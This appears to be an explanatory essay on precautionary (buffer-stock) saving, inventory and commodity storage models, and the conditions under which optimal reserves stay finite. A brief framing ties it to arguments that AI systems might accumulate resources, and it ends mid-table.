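# Buffer-stock saving: why precautionary wealth targets stay finite, and what that implies for AI resource acquisition

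## Saving under uncertain income: the basic problem

Buffer-stock saving means holding a limited reserve of wealth against bad luck. The saver builds the reserve up when it is low and spends some of it when it is high. Economists developed the theory mostly for households, whose wages may fall or stop, and the standard example is a family that keeps a few months' pay in the bank. Another kind of saver would keep accumulating because no reserve is large enough. Economists can state quite exactly how an agent's preferences and surroundings determine which kind of saver it is. This matters in AI safety because some writers argue that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to gather money, computing power and other resources. If part of the reason is protection against an uncertain future, the theory can help identify when an AI system would stop gathering resources for that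 purpose.

### The saver's choice

An agent starts a period with some cash on hand, m: everything it could spend now, assets and this period's income together. It spends c and keeps m − c. What it keeps grows by the return factor R, so with a 4 percent return R is 1.04 and 100 saved becomes 104. Then the next income, y, arrives, and the agent did not know how large it would be when it chose c. Next period's cash on hand is therefore

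mₜ₊₁ = R(mₜ − cₜ) + yₜ₊₁

The economists Carroll and Kimball (2006), in *Precautionary Saving and Precautionary Wealth*, suggest picturing m as a bank balance just after the paycheck and the interest have come in. They take income as outside the agent's control. (Working more is another way to prepare for trouble, but most of the literature ignores it.)

Spending c gives the agent utility u(c), and each extra unit of spending adds a little less utility than the one before. That addition is marginal utility, u′(c). The agent also weights next period's utility by a discount factor β; at β = 0.96, a given pleasure next year counts for 96 percent of the same pleasure now. If the agent chooses c as well as it can, then

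u′(cₜ) = βR Eₜ[u′(cₜ₊₁)]

Economists call this condition the Euler equation, and nearly every model of saving contains some version of it. The left side is what the agent loses by spending one small unit less today, and the right side is what it expects to get back. The saved unit becomes R units next period, each worth that period's marginal utility. Because the agent does not yet know its income for that period, it averages over the possibilities (the expectation E), then discounts the result by β. If the right side were larger, the agent could do better by saving a bit more; if the left were larger, it could do better by spending more, provided it had the cash or could borrow it.

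Without income risk, the product βR determines how spending changes over time. If βR = 1, the agent keeps its spending level. If βR is below 1, it prefers to spend more now and less later, because the return on saving does not make up for the delay. When income is steady, economists call this impatience. βR can be only slightly below 1. In *A Theory of the Consumption Function, With and Without Liquidity Constraints*, Carroll (2001) uses R = 1.04 and β = 0.96, which gives βR = 0.9984.

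### Risk aversion is not enough

What happens to saving when income becomes risky depends on the shape of u, and two shapes dominate the literature.

With constant relative risk aversion, the utility of consumption c is u(c) = c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or the logarithm of c when γ = 1. An agent with this utility function is equally averse to a gamble over a tenth of its spending whether it is rich or poor, and γ measures how much it dislikes such gambles. Carroll gives the example of an even chance of consuming $50,000 or $100,000. At γ = 0, the gamble is worth its average, $75,000. At γ = 2, it is worth the same as a certain $66,666 or so, and this value approaches $50,000 as γ grows without limit. Economists generally consider values of γ from 1 to 5 plausible, but the true value is uncertain. Carroll and Kimball report an estimate of about 1.4 from households' spending over their lives and a median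 of 6.3 from a survey about hypothetical gambles.

Quadratic utility, u(c) = ηc − c²/2 with η some large number, has a marginal utility of η − c, which is a straight line. This makes the saving problem solvable with pencil and paper. But it also oddly implies that consuming more than a "bliss point" of c = η makes the agent worse off, and that the agent becomes more averse to risk as it gets richer.

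Both kinds of agent are risk averse, in that each would pay to be rid of a gamble, but risk aversion alone does not make an agent save more when its income becomes less certain. Leland (1968), in *Saving and Uncertainty*, was the first to show that marginal utility must also be convex (u‴ > 0). This is because the right side of the Euler equation contains an average of marginal utilities. When marginal utility is convex, it rises steeply as consumption falls and declines only gently as consumption grows. Spreading out next period's outcomes around the same mean therefore raises the average, and the agent has to save more to make the two sides equal again. If marginal utility is linear, the same spread leaves both the average and saving unchanged.

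Miles Kimball named this property prudence. His paper *Precautionary Saving in the Small and in the Large* (1990) showed that the theory of precautionary saving has the same mathematical structure as the theory of risk aversion, but uses derivatives one order higher. Absolute risk aversion is −u″/u′, and absolute prudence is −u‴/u″. Risk aversion determines how much an agent would pay to avoid a risk, while prudence determines how much it changes its saving in response to a risk it cannot avoid. Under constant-relative-risk-aversion utility the two rise together, since relative prudence (absolute prudence times c) is γ + 1, whereas quadratic utility has risk aversion but zero prudence.

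### A two-period example

Two savers each live for two periods and have 100 today. Setting β = R = 1 keeps time preference out of the example. In the safe case, each saver also receives 100 in the second period, and in the risky case, 50 or 150 with equal probability, which is 100 on average. One saver has logarithmic utility, so marginal utility is 1/c. The other has quadratic utility with η = 200, so marginal utility is 200 − c.

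In the safe case, neither saves anything, because spending is already level at 100 in each period and moving money between periods could only make them worse off.

Now the risky case, and suppose for a moment that both still save nothing. For the quadratic saver, marginal utility in the second period is 150 after bad luck and 50 after good luck. The average is 100, exactly its value today, so the Euler equation holds and there is nothing to change. For the logarithmic saver the two values are 0.0200 and 0.0067, with an average of 0.0133, against 0.0100 today. The equation fails. This saver should put aside an amount s such that

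1/(100 − s) = ½ [1/(50 + s) + 1/(150 + s)]

which simplifies to s² + 100s − 1250 = 0, and so s = 11.24.

| | Logarithmic saver | Quadratic saver |
|---|---|---|
| Saves when next income is surely 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Saves when next income is 50 or 150 | 11.24 | 0 |
| Sure income worth as much as the gamble, if nothing is saved | 86.60 | 88.20 |

The last row shows that only the logarithmic saver responds to the gamble by saving, even though the two savers dislike it almost equally (at a consumption of 100 their absolute risk aversion is identical). The 11.24 is precautionary saving in the strict sense, meaning saving done only because future income is uncertain. It grows quickly with the size of the risk. If the two possible incomes are 75 and 125, the logarithmic saver puts aside only 3.03, so doubling the spread multiplies saving by almost four.

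Holding the mean fixed is important here and easy to get wrong. Sandmo (1970), in *The Effect of Uncertainty on Saving Decisions*, does it by multiplying every possible income by the same factor and then subtracting a constant to restore the mean. For example, equally likely incomes of 10 or 20 become 12 or 24 when multiplied by 1.2, then 9 or 21 after subtracting 3. The variance rises from 25 to 36 and the mean stays at 15. Many real risks, such as unemployment and illness, lower the mean as well as adding spread, because they can take income away with no matching chance of a windfall.

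Ventura and Horioka (2025), in *Do Non-Prudent Consumers Ever Engage in Precautionary Saving?*, base their first argument on such one-sided risks. Their example is a saver with quadratic utility and an income of 20 in each of two periods, who saves 5 when faced with a 50% chance of losing all of the second income. But this risk lowers the average second income from 20 to 10, and the same saver would also save 5 if that income were certain to be 10, so the uncertainty itself adds nothing to saving. Ventura and Horioka acknowledge this and give such saving a separate name.

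Their second example keeps the mean fixed, and they conclude that even pure precautionary saving can arise without prudence. The saver there can trade two assets, a riskless one and one that pays only in the good state. It buys the first by selling the second and ends up fully insured. The saver does demand a safe asset, but its first-period spending stays at 4, so it moves nothing from the present to the future. If precautionary saving means spending less today because of risk, as Carroll and Kimball use the term, the example does not contradict Leland's condition. That condition does depend on agents maximising expected utility. Ventura and Horioka point to a 1987 proof by Menahem Yaari that, under a different theory of choice, any risk-averse agent will save against risk, whether or not it is prudent.

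Sandmo added another restriction, on where the risk lies. In the cases above, savings protect against risky income because the savings themselves are safe. Alfred Marshall had described the reverse case, in which a peasant saves up a little store and sees someone stronger take it. When the return on savings is risky, saving more builds a larger reserve but also exposes more wealth to loss. With constant relative risk aversion, a riskier return raises saving if γ is above 1, lowers it if γ is below 1, and has no effect if γ is exactly 1.

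### What economists believed before

The idea of a reserve is older than the theory of prudence. In 1957 Milton Friedman published *A Theory of the Consumption Function*, which introduced the permanent income hypothesis. Its last chapter, *Summary and Conclusion*, gives the example of men who earn $100 a week and spend $100 a week. In records for a single day, the one-seventh who happen to have been paid appear to save a great deal, while everyone else appears to be living beyond their means. Friedman held that a year is also too short a period to judge by. He divided income into a permanent part, which lasts, and a transitory part, made up of one-off gains and losses. In his theory, people plan to consume a fraction k of their permanent income, and transitory income mainly adds to or reduces their assets. The fraction k does not vary with the size of permanent income, but it does depend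 on the interest rate, tastes, how uncertain income is and how much wealth people already hold.

Uncertainty gives people another reason to hold wealth, as Friedman wrote in *The Implications of the Pure Theory of Consumer Behavior* (1957). Under certainty they hold it to even out their spending or to earn interest. Under uncertainty they also want "a reserve for emergencies", and what matters is the size of that reserve relative to permanent income. Friedman thought the data showed this. Wage earners consumed 90 to 95 percent of their permanent income and entrepreneurs 80 to 90 percent, while the chance swings in entrepreneurs' incomes were about twice as large. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems because, as Sandmo pointed out, what the self-employed earn next year may depend on what they save and invest this year. Their risk is therefore partly a risk to the return on saving,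 and theory makes no firm prediction about whether that kind of risk raises or lowers saving.

Friedman never derived any of this from a utility function. Carroll recounts that the economists who did so in the following decades could not solve the general problem with risky labour income, so they solved two special cases, one with no income risk and one with quadratic utility. In either case, households keep no emergency reserve and spend at most about 5 percent of a windfall in the first year, whereas Friedman had said about a third. When Robert Hall and Frederic Mishkin found a figure of around 20 percent in American data in 1982, they inferred that 15 to 20 percent of consumers were not behaving as the theory predicted. Carroll thinks the consumers were behaving sensibly and the theory had left out their reason for caution.

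### Why caution alone sets no limit

Putting prudence back explains why people hold reserves, but not why those reserves are a particular size. The two-period example takes the saver's starting resources as given, and Carroll and Kimball note that such a model cannot show how much wealth precaution leads people to hold in the long run.

If the logarithmic saver has 500 today instead of 100, and still faces future income of either 50 or 150, the risk adds 4.11 to saving, down from 11.24. With 5,000 today, it adds 0.49. This extra saving shrinks as wealth grows, because the uncertain income becomes a smaller share of what the saver will live on, but it does not reach zero at any finite level of wealth. Carroll and Kimball find the same pattern in a model with an unlimited number of periods, where the effect of income risk on spending vanishes only as wealth goes to infinity.

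So more saving always provides some further protection. A saver with βR = 1 who lives past the second period will face the same choice again, on average with more wealth than before, and will again have a reason to add to it. The additions get smaller, but their total can still grow without limit, and the desire for safety does not set a level of wealth at which the saver would stop.

The stock stays finite only if something offsets prudence. Impatience could do this, and in Carroll's later models it produces a definite target for wealth relative to income. The cost of holding the stock, or a return that falls as wealth accumulates, could also offset prudence.

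## Stockpiles capped by storage costs, from the 1950s

The most obvious of these limits is the cost of holding a stock. Grain rots, storage space costs rent, and money tied up in goods earns no interest. In the 1950s, well before Leland's paper on prudence, economists and mathematicians worked out how such costs limit a stock. They began with a single organisation that has to guess how much of something it will need.

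### One organisation, one period

Suppose a hospital stocks an item at the start of the month and cannot reorder until the end. Each unit of unmet demand costs b, perhaps because staff have to find an expensive substitute, and each unit left over costs h. Let S be the stock and F(S) the probability that demand is at most S.

Now add one more unit. With probability 1 − F(S) somebody needs it, and it saves b. With probability F(S) nobody does, and it costs h. The hospital should keep adding units as long as the expected saving is larger than the expected cost, so the best stock is the one at which b(1 − F(S)) = hF(S), or

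F(S) = b/(b + h)

If demand follows a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, and b = 9, the best stock depends on h as follows.

| Cost of a leftover unit (h) | Probability that the stock suffices | Best stock (S) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 126 |
| 0.1 | 0.989 | 146 |
| 0.01 | 0.9989 | 161 |
| 0.001 | 0.99989 | 174 |

When h = 1 and the stock is 126, one more unit has a 10 percent chance of saving 9 and a 90 percent chance of costing 1, so its expected saving and expected cost are both 0.9. At a stock of 150, the chance that anyone needs another unit is only 0.6 percent, so that unit would save 0.06 on average and cost 0.99.

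Extra stock always offers some protection here, just as extra wealth does for the logarithmic saver. But the benefit of one more unit shrinks towards zero while its cost does not, so the stock is finite at any positive h. The stock grows without limit as h approaches zero, but slowly. The three tenfold cuts in the table add 20, 15 and 13 units. If demand had a ceiling, the stock would stay finite even with free storage, because a hospital that could never need more than 200 units would have no reason to hold 201.

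The hospital holds a buffer even if it is not risk averse, because it minimises average cost and running short costs more than having some left over. If b and h were equal, it would stock exactly 100.

Arrow, Harris and Marschak (1951), in *Optimal Inventory Policy*, derived a more general condition that includes a fixed penalty for running out and discounts for bulk purchases. Without those two terms, it reduces to the rule above. They counted spoilage, leakage and obsolescence among the costs of carrying a stock. By their numbers, it is expensive to be nearly certain of meeting demand. A stock two standard deviations above average demand makes sense if meeting one unit of demand is worth 44 times what it costs to buy and hold a unit. For three standard deviations, the ratio rises to 740.

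In practice, b is hard to estimate. Outside a commercial firm, people can estimate the damage from a shortage only roughly, and it may be enormous. Arrow and colleagues mentioned Richard III, who offered his kingdom for a horse. They suggested checking an estimate of b by looking at the probability of running out that it implies.

### Reordering

Most organisations can reorder, and each order has a fixed handling cost. Arrow and colleagues studied a rule under which an organisation waits until its stock falls to s or below, then orders enough to bring it back up to S. They assumed this form of rule and looked for the best values of s and S. Herbert Scarf proved in 1960 that no other kind of rule does better if the cost of an order is a fixed charge plus a constant price per unit and the other costs are convex. Donald Iglehart extended this result to an infinite horizon in 1963, in *Optimality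 of (s, S) Policies in the Infinite Horizon Dynamic Inventory Problem*.

The handling charge is a second reason to hold stock, and stock held for this reason responds quite differently to holding costs. If demand is known to be x units per period, each order carries a charge of K, and holding a unit for one period costs h, the best order size is √(2Kx/h). With x = 100 and K = 50, that is 100 units at h = 1, 316 at h = 0.1 and 1,000 at h = 0.01. The slow growth in the table above therefore applies to the buffer against uncertain demand, while a stock that also saves on ordering can grow much faster as storage gets cheaper.

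Bulk discounts can remove the limit. Arrow and colleagues found that no finite order is best if ordering one more unit lowers the price by more than it adds to the cost of storage. A positive holding cost alone is therefore not enough to keep a stock finite, because the terms of acquisition matter too.

### Grain merchants and the no-profit condition

These models need a figure for the cost of a shortage, which in a grain market comes from the price. *Carryover levels for grains* (Gustafson 1958), a US Department of Agriculture bulletin, set out a method for calculating how much grain to carry from one year to the next. Later economists asked how much a market would carry if no one controlled the total. *A Simple Competitive Model with Production and Storage* (Scheinkman and Schechtman 1983) proved that such a market has an equilibrium when producers decide both how hard to work on the next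 crop and how much of the current one to store. Jeffrey Williams and Brian Wright published a book on the subject in 1991, and Angus Deaton and Guy Laroque began testing the model on price data soon afterwards.

The merchants in the standard model are risk neutral, and each is too small to affect the price. They also have rational expectations, meaning that they know the true probabilities of future harvests and prices. Let p be the price of a bushel, d the share of stored grain that spoils in a year, k the fee for storing a bushel, and R the return factor on money invested elsewhere. Whenever merchants hold any grain,

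pₜ = (1 − d) E[pₜ₊₁] / R − k

Under the no-profit condition, today's price equals next year's expected price less spoilage, interest and the fee. If today's price were lower, merchants could expect to profit from storing and would buy more, and if it were higher, they would sell.

An example shows how this limits the stock. Suppose 5 percent of stored grain spoils, interest is 4 percent and there is no fee. The price is 300 − 2x when people consume x bushels. This year's harvest was good, at 120 bushels. Next year's will be 80 or 120 with equal probability and, for simplicity, nobody stores grain beyond then.

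| Bushels stored | Price today | Expected price next year | Value today of a stored bushel | Expected gain per bushel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0 | 100.0 | 91.3 | 31.3 |
| 4 | 68.0 | 92.4 | 84.4 | 16.4 |
| 8.4 | 76.8 | 84.1 | 76.8 | 0 |
| 12 | 84.0 | 77.2 | 70.5 | −13.5 |

The first merchant to store a bushel can expect to gain 31.3. But each stored bushel raises today's price, because nobody eats it this year, and lowers next year's, because most of it will reach the market then. The expected price rise therefore shrinks as stocks grow. At 8.4 bushels, merchants still expect the price to rise by about 7, but spoilage and interest offset the whole rise, so they stop adding to their stocks.

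With no spoilage or interest, merchants would store 10 bushels in this example and even out the price completely. If spoilage and interest together took 40 percent of a stored bushel's value, they would store nothing, even after this good harvest.

The spread between harvests of 80 and 120 doesn't affect the answer, because the demand curve here is a straight line. The saver with quadratic utility was indifferent to spread for the same reason. If shortages raise prices more than gluts lower them, uncertainty raises the expected price and merchants store more.

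Farmers' actual costs also include the storage facility and the interest on the grain inside it, according to *Cost of Storing Grain* (Edwards, 2015). Colorado State University Extension (2025) counts depreciation, interest, taxes and insurance as the facility's fixed costs. Capacity also limits stockpiles. *Estimating the Competitive Storage Model with Stochastic Trends in Commodity Prices* (2020) uses a version of the model with a maximum capacity, beyond which merchants cannot store more even if they expect a profit.

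### Why stocks run out

If this year's harvest is instead 80 and nothing is in store, today's price is 140, while a bushel kept for next year is worth only 91.3 today. Anyone who stored a bushel would expect to lose almost 49. Merchants would like to bring grain back from next year's harvest, but they can't, so the stock stays at zero. In this example, they store grain only when the supply is above about 104 bushels.

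The same thing happens with an endless series of harvests. Merchants build up stocks after good harvests and sell them off after bad ones, but sooner or later several bad years in a row use up the stocks. Merchants then have nothing to sell when the next bad harvest comes, and the price jumps. The model therefore predicts long periods of fairly steady prices with occasional sharp spikes.

How much merchants hold between those spikes depends heavily on costs. Gouel, Ma and Stachurski (2023), in *Interest Rate Dynamics and Commodity Prices*, simulated a temporary rise of one percentage point in the real interest rate. Stocks fell for more than a year and had not fully recovered after four years. The merchants' own sales lowered the price, which made further selling less attractive and kept them from emptying their stores. Stocks fell more sharply when other storage costs were lower.

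*Storage Options and Endogenous Commodity Prices in Continuous Time* (Karimi, Salavati and Adibi, 2026) compared the effects of risk and cost in a related model. Greater volatility made the option to store more valuable but only modestly changed the point at which owners sell. A higher discount rate changed that point much more, making owners readier to sell at once.

### When storage costs nothing

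If grain never spoils, interest is zero and storage is free, the merchants in the two-year example store 10 bushels instead of 8.4. The effect is much larger with an endless series of harvests.

Without costs, today's price equals next year's expected price whenever merchants hold grain, and exceeds it whenever they have run out. So people never expect the price to rise, and they expect it to fall whenever stocks are empty. Each time stocks ran out, the average price would have to drop a little, and nothing would bring it back up. The market could therefore keep the same average price decade after decade only if stocks never ran out. But a long enough run of bad harvests will empty any store of limited size, so no stable pattern is possible with a finite stock.

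Gouel and colleagues proved a general version of this result for the case without a storage fee. If interest plus spoilage is below zero, the standard model has no equilibrium at all. If the sum is exactly zero, it has none in which stocks ever run out. A fee on each stored bushel would also remove the conflict, because merchants would then hold grain only when they expected its price to rise. (Deaton's model of households that cannot borrow has nearly the same mathematics, with impatience in place of storage costs.)

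Real interest rates are often negative, but the condition does not have to hold every year. When interest rates vary, Gouel and colleagues showed that it is enough for spoilage plus the yield on very long-term safe bonds to be positive. They estimated from US data for 1962 to 2022 that the real one-year rate averaged about 0.6 percent, with a standard deviation of about 3 points. At those values the condition holds even for a good that does not spoil, though only narrowly.

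If a stock grows by itself, a higher holding cost is needed to limit it. Karimi and colleagues let the available supply grow at some average rate, and their proof that an equilibrium exists requires this rate to be no higher than interest plus spoilage. This condition is sufficient, so an equilibrium might still exist at higher growth rates.

### How well the model fits commodity prices

Deaton and Laroque (1992), in *On the Behaviour of Commodity Prices*, tested the model on thirteen commodities. The model accounted for rare, violent price spikes and for spikes being larger than slumps. For most of the commodities, the average and variability of next year's price, given this year's, also matched the theory's predictions.

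Commodity prices are strongly autocorrelated, meaning that a high price one year tends to follow a high price the year before. Storage should produce some of this autocorrelation, because merchants carry part of a good harvest forward and so keep prices low for several years. Deaton and Laroque concluded that storage did not fully explain the high autocorrelation in the data. In *Competitive Storage and Commodity Price Dynamics* (1996), they went further and found that speculators' buying and selling could not be its source.

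Part of the problem turned out to be computational. The model's price function has no exact formula, so researchers calculate it at a grid of stock levels and interpolate. The function bends sharply at the point where stocks run out, and a coarse grid can approximate this bend poorly. *The empirical relevance of the competitive storage model* (Cafiero, Bobenrieth and colleagues, 2011) re-estimated the 1996 model on the same data by the same method, but with a much finer grid. Most of the estimates changed considerably. For seven commodities (coffee, copper, jute, maize, palm oil, sugar and tin), the results supported a version with a constant storage fee and no spoilage, and its predicted autocorrelation matched the data. Stocks rarely ran out in this version, except for sugar.

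Legrand (2023) replicated these results but found them fragile, particularly sensitive to the choice of estimator and to the use of yearly averages. Averaging prices over a year can create a spurious resemblance between one year and the next.

Bobenrieth, Bobenrieth and colleagues (2021) offer another explanation for the missing persistence. In *Putting the empirical commodity storage model back on track*, they argue that earlier tests went wrong by neglecting a small long-run trend in prices. A steady decline in prices hurts a merchant much as spoilage does, because the stored grain loses value, so a test that ignores the trend will misjudge the cost of holding grain.

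Demand may also explain some of the persistence in prices. When Gouel and colleagues let interest rates affect only the merchants' decisions, their simulated prices had an autocorrelation of 0.61. This rose to 0.88 when interest rates also affected demand for the commodity. Because slow changes in demand can produce much of the same persistence, a close match between storage theory and price persistence is weaker evidence for the theory than it looks.

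So the 1996 rejection is weaker than it was, but price data give only indirect support to the idea that holding costs cap stocks. Gouel and Legrand (2021) object that estimates from prices alone need restrictive assumptions and cannot recover all of the model's parameters. Their later work on grain uses quantities as well as prices. They also found that different kinds of storage cost have indistinguishable effects on the usual summary statistics of prices, so researchers cannot tell from a good fit whether spoilage, interest or upkeep limits the stock.

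Records from individual farms provide a more direct test of the mechanism. AGCanada reported on a study of Illinois grain farms by economists at the Universities of Illinois and Missouri. The study found that some farmers hold less grain when the cost of capital rises, while others don't respond to the increase. The report describes a "store-and-ignore" type and farmers whose decisions depend on their need for cash or their tax bill.

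## Savers who accumulate without limit, 1975 to 2000

Money in a bank does not rot and usually earns interest, so only impatience can keep a household's savings finite. From the 1970s, a few mathematical economists worked out how impatient a saver who lives forever must be for this to happen. They mostly studied savers who can borrow little or nothing and whose incomes fluctuate but do not grow.

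### No interest and no discounting

The simplest case has R = 1 and β = 1, so savings earn no interest and the saver cares equally about all periods. Schechtman studied this case in his Berkeley thesis, *Some Applications of Competitive Prices to Dynamic Programming Problems Under Uncertainty* (1973), which led to a journal article in 1976. Each period's income was an independent draw from the same distribution, between zero and some maximum. Without discounting, utility over endless periods can add up to infinity, so he solved the problem for a fixed number of periods and then let that number grow.

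Menahem Yaari had concluded that a saver who can borrow freely at zero interest should spend its mean income. Schechtman ruled out borrowing and proved that the saver then does better by spending slightly less than its mean income at every finite stock, with the gap closing as the stock grows. Suppose income is 50 or 150 with equal probability, and the saver spends 100 whenever it has 100. Its stock then moves up or down by 50 at random, and such a random walk always returns to zero eventually. The next bad draw leaves the saver with only 50 to spend. Under Schechtman's rule, spending instead tends to 100 while the stock goes to infinity.

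Truman Bewley's *The permanent income hypothesis* (1977) kept the ban on borrowing but allowed some discounting and let good and bad years cluster. Income only had to be stationary, meaning that the probabilities governing it do not change over time. As the horizon lengthened and β approached 1, marginal utility settled at a constant, so income risk no longer affected the saver.

Walsh (1985), in *Borrowing Restrictions and Wealth Constraints*, thought this result was inconsistent with the evidence. Families close to insuring themselves completely would hold far more than the American families in a 1983 survey, of whom 12 percent had no financial assets and almost 40 percent had less than $1,000.

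### The convergence argument

In *Optimal Intertemporal Consumption under Uncertainty* (2000), a version of which circulated as a working paper in 1984, Chamberlain and Wilson gave the most general treatment of savers who do discount the future. They allowed the interest rate to vary as well as income, but the argument is easier to follow with a constant R.

A saver who has reached its borrowing limit can always save one unit more but cannot spend one unit more. The Euler equation therefore becomes an inequality:

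u′(cₜ) ≥ βR Eₜ[u′(cₜ₊₁)]

The two sides are equal unless the saver has spent everything available. Now define

Mₜ = (βR)ᵗ u′(cₜ)

Multiplying the inequality by (βR)ᵗ gives Eₜ[Mₜ₊₁] ≤ Mₜ, so M is never expected to rise. M is also never negative. Mathematicians call such a quantity a nonnegative supermartingale. Another example is the fortune of a gambler in a casino that gives no credit and offers no favourable bets.

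Joseph Doob proved that a non-negative supermartingale converges to a finite value with probability one. If the price M of an asset kept swinging between 10 and 20 forever, a trader could repeatedly buy at 10 and sell at 20, risking at most 10 on the last purchase. The expected profit would grow without limit, which is impossible if the price is never expected to rise.

This theorem does not require income to follow any regular pattern. Schechtman and Bewley had also used it, but they needed a form of the law of large numbers as well, so they had to assume that income was stationary. With discounting, Chamberlain and Wilson could drop that assumption.

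### βR above 1

If βR is greater than 1, (βR)ᵗ grows without limit, so M can converge to a finite value only if marginal utility falls to zero. That requires consumption to go to infinity. If income has a ceiling, wealth must also go to infinity to pay for that consumption.

With logarithmic utility, marginal utility is 1/c, and at βR = 1.01 consumption must grow by at least 1 percent a year in the long run. This result does not depend on risk. Chamberlain and Wilson needed to assume only that the saver has some positive income at some point, and a saver with a riskless income would also accumulate forever.

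Schechtman's thesis already showed that a prudent saver's cash on hand is never expected to fall from one period to the next if βR is at least 1 and income is independent across periods.

### βR equal to 1

At βR = 1, the factor (βR)ᵗ is always 1, so marginal utility itself converges. Consumption must therefore either level off or grow without limit.

If the saver knows its future income, consumption normally levels off. Chamberlain and Wilson proved that consumption never falls and that it approaches the highest level the saver can sustain. With a steady income of 100 and no initial wealth, the saver spends 100 every year and saves nothing.

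If income each year is either 50 or 150, consumption cannot level off. Suppose R = 1.04 and spending has settled at 110. A saver who carries 250 from one year to the next earns 10 in interest, which would cover the gap between income and spending if income were always 100. But each year's income is 50 above or below 100, and interest compounds the difference, so an extra 50 becomes about 355 after fifty years. The stock stays within bounds only if the present value of all future income, added to current wealth, is exactly enough to pay for spending of 110 forever. If it is lower, the saver runs out of money and has to spend less. If it is higher, the stock grows without limit, and a saver that wealthy would want to spend more than 110. The same argument rules out any other finite level, so marginal utility must fall to zero, with consumption and wealth going to infinity.

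Moving from a safe income to a risky one takes the saver from no savings to unlimited savings. Chamberlain and Wilson required that the present value of future income always remain uncertain. Specifically, at every date, the probability that it falls outside any sufficiently narrow range must be at least some fixed positive number. If income has a ceiling, it is enough that the variance of this present value, given what the saver knows at the time, never drops below some positive number. Independent draws with any spread meet this condition, but an income that eventually becomes a fixed pension does not. When the condition fails, consumption may level off.

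Açıkgöz (2016), in *On the Existence and Uniqueness of Stationary Equilibrium in Bewley Economies*, mentions another exception, from research on people who choose how much to work. People who become rich enough stop working, so they no longer have a risky wage, and their wealth stays bounded even at βR = 1.

Chamberlain and Wilson also assumed that utility is bounded above and below, which excludes constant relative risk aversion, as Ma, Stachurski and Toda (2020) point out in *The Income Fluctuation Problem and the Evolution of Wealth*. Marilda Sotomayor's *On income fluctuations and capital gains* (1984) had allowed unbounded utility, but only with independent draws of income.

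### Mean income or unlimited consumption

Deaton (1989), in *Saving and Liquidity Constraints*, wrote that when βR = 1, consumption converges to mean income while assets tend to infinity. This is Schechtman's result, and it holds when interest and discounting are both zero. If R = 1.04 and β = 1/1.04, βR is also 1, but consumption goes to infinity.

A stock that earns interest is a source of income. At 4 percent, a stock of 2,500 yields 100 a year, so a saver whose wealth keeps growing has no reason to limit its spending to its mean wage. A stock that earns nothing can only cover bad years, because a saver that spent more than its mean income on average would eventually use up the stock, however large it was.

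### What drives the accumulation, and how fast

Chamberlain and Wilson were dissatisfied with their own explanation of the result at βR = 1. They thought it was misleading to attribute the result to risk aversion, which might explain why expected wealth is higher but not why consumption grows without limit. Every explanation they could think of relied on the convergence theorem.

The argument needs only that marginal utility falls as consumption rises. It doesn't require marginal utility to be convex, so prudence isn't the explanation either. Açıkgöz reached the same conclusion. He proved, without the convergence theorem, that average wealth grows without limit as βR rises towards 1, and he attributed this to the borrowing limit.

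The quadratic saver in the two-period example did not respond to risk, consistent with Leland's condition, but with a third period and a borrowing limit it does. Let β = R = 1 again, with marginal utility of 200 − c and incomes of 100, then 50 or 150, then 100. If the saver can borrow, it still saves nothing in the first period, because it can borrow against the third income if the second is low. If it cannot borrow, it saves 7.14. The borrowing limit makes a bad draw worse without making a good one better, so the saver acts as if it were prudent.

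The quadratic saver, however, eventually has enough. Marginal utility goes to zero by the convergence argument, and with quadratic utility it reaches zero at the bliss point, which here is consumption of 200. With R = 1.04 and an income of either 50 or 150, a saver who carries over 3,750 can spend 200 every year even if its income is always 50, so more wealth would be of no use to it. Consumption and the need for wealth are unlimited only if more consumption always adds utility.

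At βR = 1, spending can grow extremely slowly even for savers who accumulate without limit. For example, a saver with constant relative risk aversion of γ = 2, an income of 50 or 150, R = 1.04 and wealth of about 2,500 spends about 200 a year. By a rough calculation, its spending would take around 8,000 years on average to double. Growth is this slow because the saver has little risk left to guard against. When its income differs from the mean by 50, its spending changes by only about 1.9. At βR = 1.01, its spending would double in about 140 years. Over any realistic period, how far βR is above 1 matters much more than whether it reaches 1 exactly.

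The growth is not steady either. Chamberlain and Wilson showed that if βR = 1 and income alone always keeps marginal utility below some ceiling, then on almost every path the stock falls to the borrowing limit at least once, but only a finite number of times, before going to infinity.

If the return varies from year to year, the average of log(βR) takes the place of βR. Consumption grows without limit if this average is positive and returns are stationary. If the average is zero and returns vary enough, consumption at some point passes any given level, even if income is safe.

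Deaton objected that people do not respond to borrowing limits by accumulating wealth indefinitely. He thought models of patient savers who live forever suited dynasties and central planners better than individual consumers.

### βR below 1

The convergence argument does not work when βR is below 1, because (βR)ᵗ then shrinks to zero by itself, so M can converge even if marginal utility does not.

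Without risk, an impatient saver runs down its assets and then spends its income as it arrives. Schechtman and Escudero (1977), in *Some results on "an income fluctuation problem"*, studied a saver that cannot borrow and whose income is an independent draw each period. According to Deaton, they found that the saver's assets stay bounded if the interest rate is zero or negative. Assets rise after good draws but keep returning to zero. With a positive interest rate, they needed an extra restriction on utility to guarantee a bound, and they gave an example in which an impatient saver's assets go to infinity with probability one.

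Exponential utility, u(c) = −e^(−θc)/θ, violates the restriction. Its absolute risk aversion is θ at every level of consumption, so the saver dislikes a gamble over 50 as much when spending 10,000 a year as when spending 100.

*Caballero Meets Bewley* (Wang 2003) gives an exact solution for exponential savers who can borrow. Apart from smoothing out temporary swings in income, they save a constant amount because of risk and spend a constant amount because of impatience, whatever their wealth. Suppose R = 1.04, β = 0.96, θ = 0.05 and income is 50 or 150. A surprise of 50 in income changes spending by 0.04/1.04 × 50, or about 1.92, in every later year. By the Euler equation, impatience then lowers next year's expected spending by 0.032 and risk raises it by 0.092, so spending is expected to rise by 0.060 a year. At 4 percent interest, each extra unit of annual spending takes 25 units of wealth,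 so wealth grows by about 1.5 a year on average, however large it already is.

The table shows the expected year-to-year change in spending for this saver and for one with constant relative risk aversion of γ = 5. The two are equally averse to risk when they spend 100.

| Spending now | Exponential: impatience | Exponential: risk | Constant relative: impatience | Constant relative: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
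| 100 | −0.032 | +0.092 | −0.032 | +0.111 |
| 1,000 | −0.032 | +0.092 | −0.32 | +0.011 |
| 10,000 | −0.032 | +0.092 | −3.2 | +0.001 |

(The figures in the last column are approximate. They assume that this saver also adjusts its spending by 1.92, which is about right for a rich saver and too low for a poor one.)

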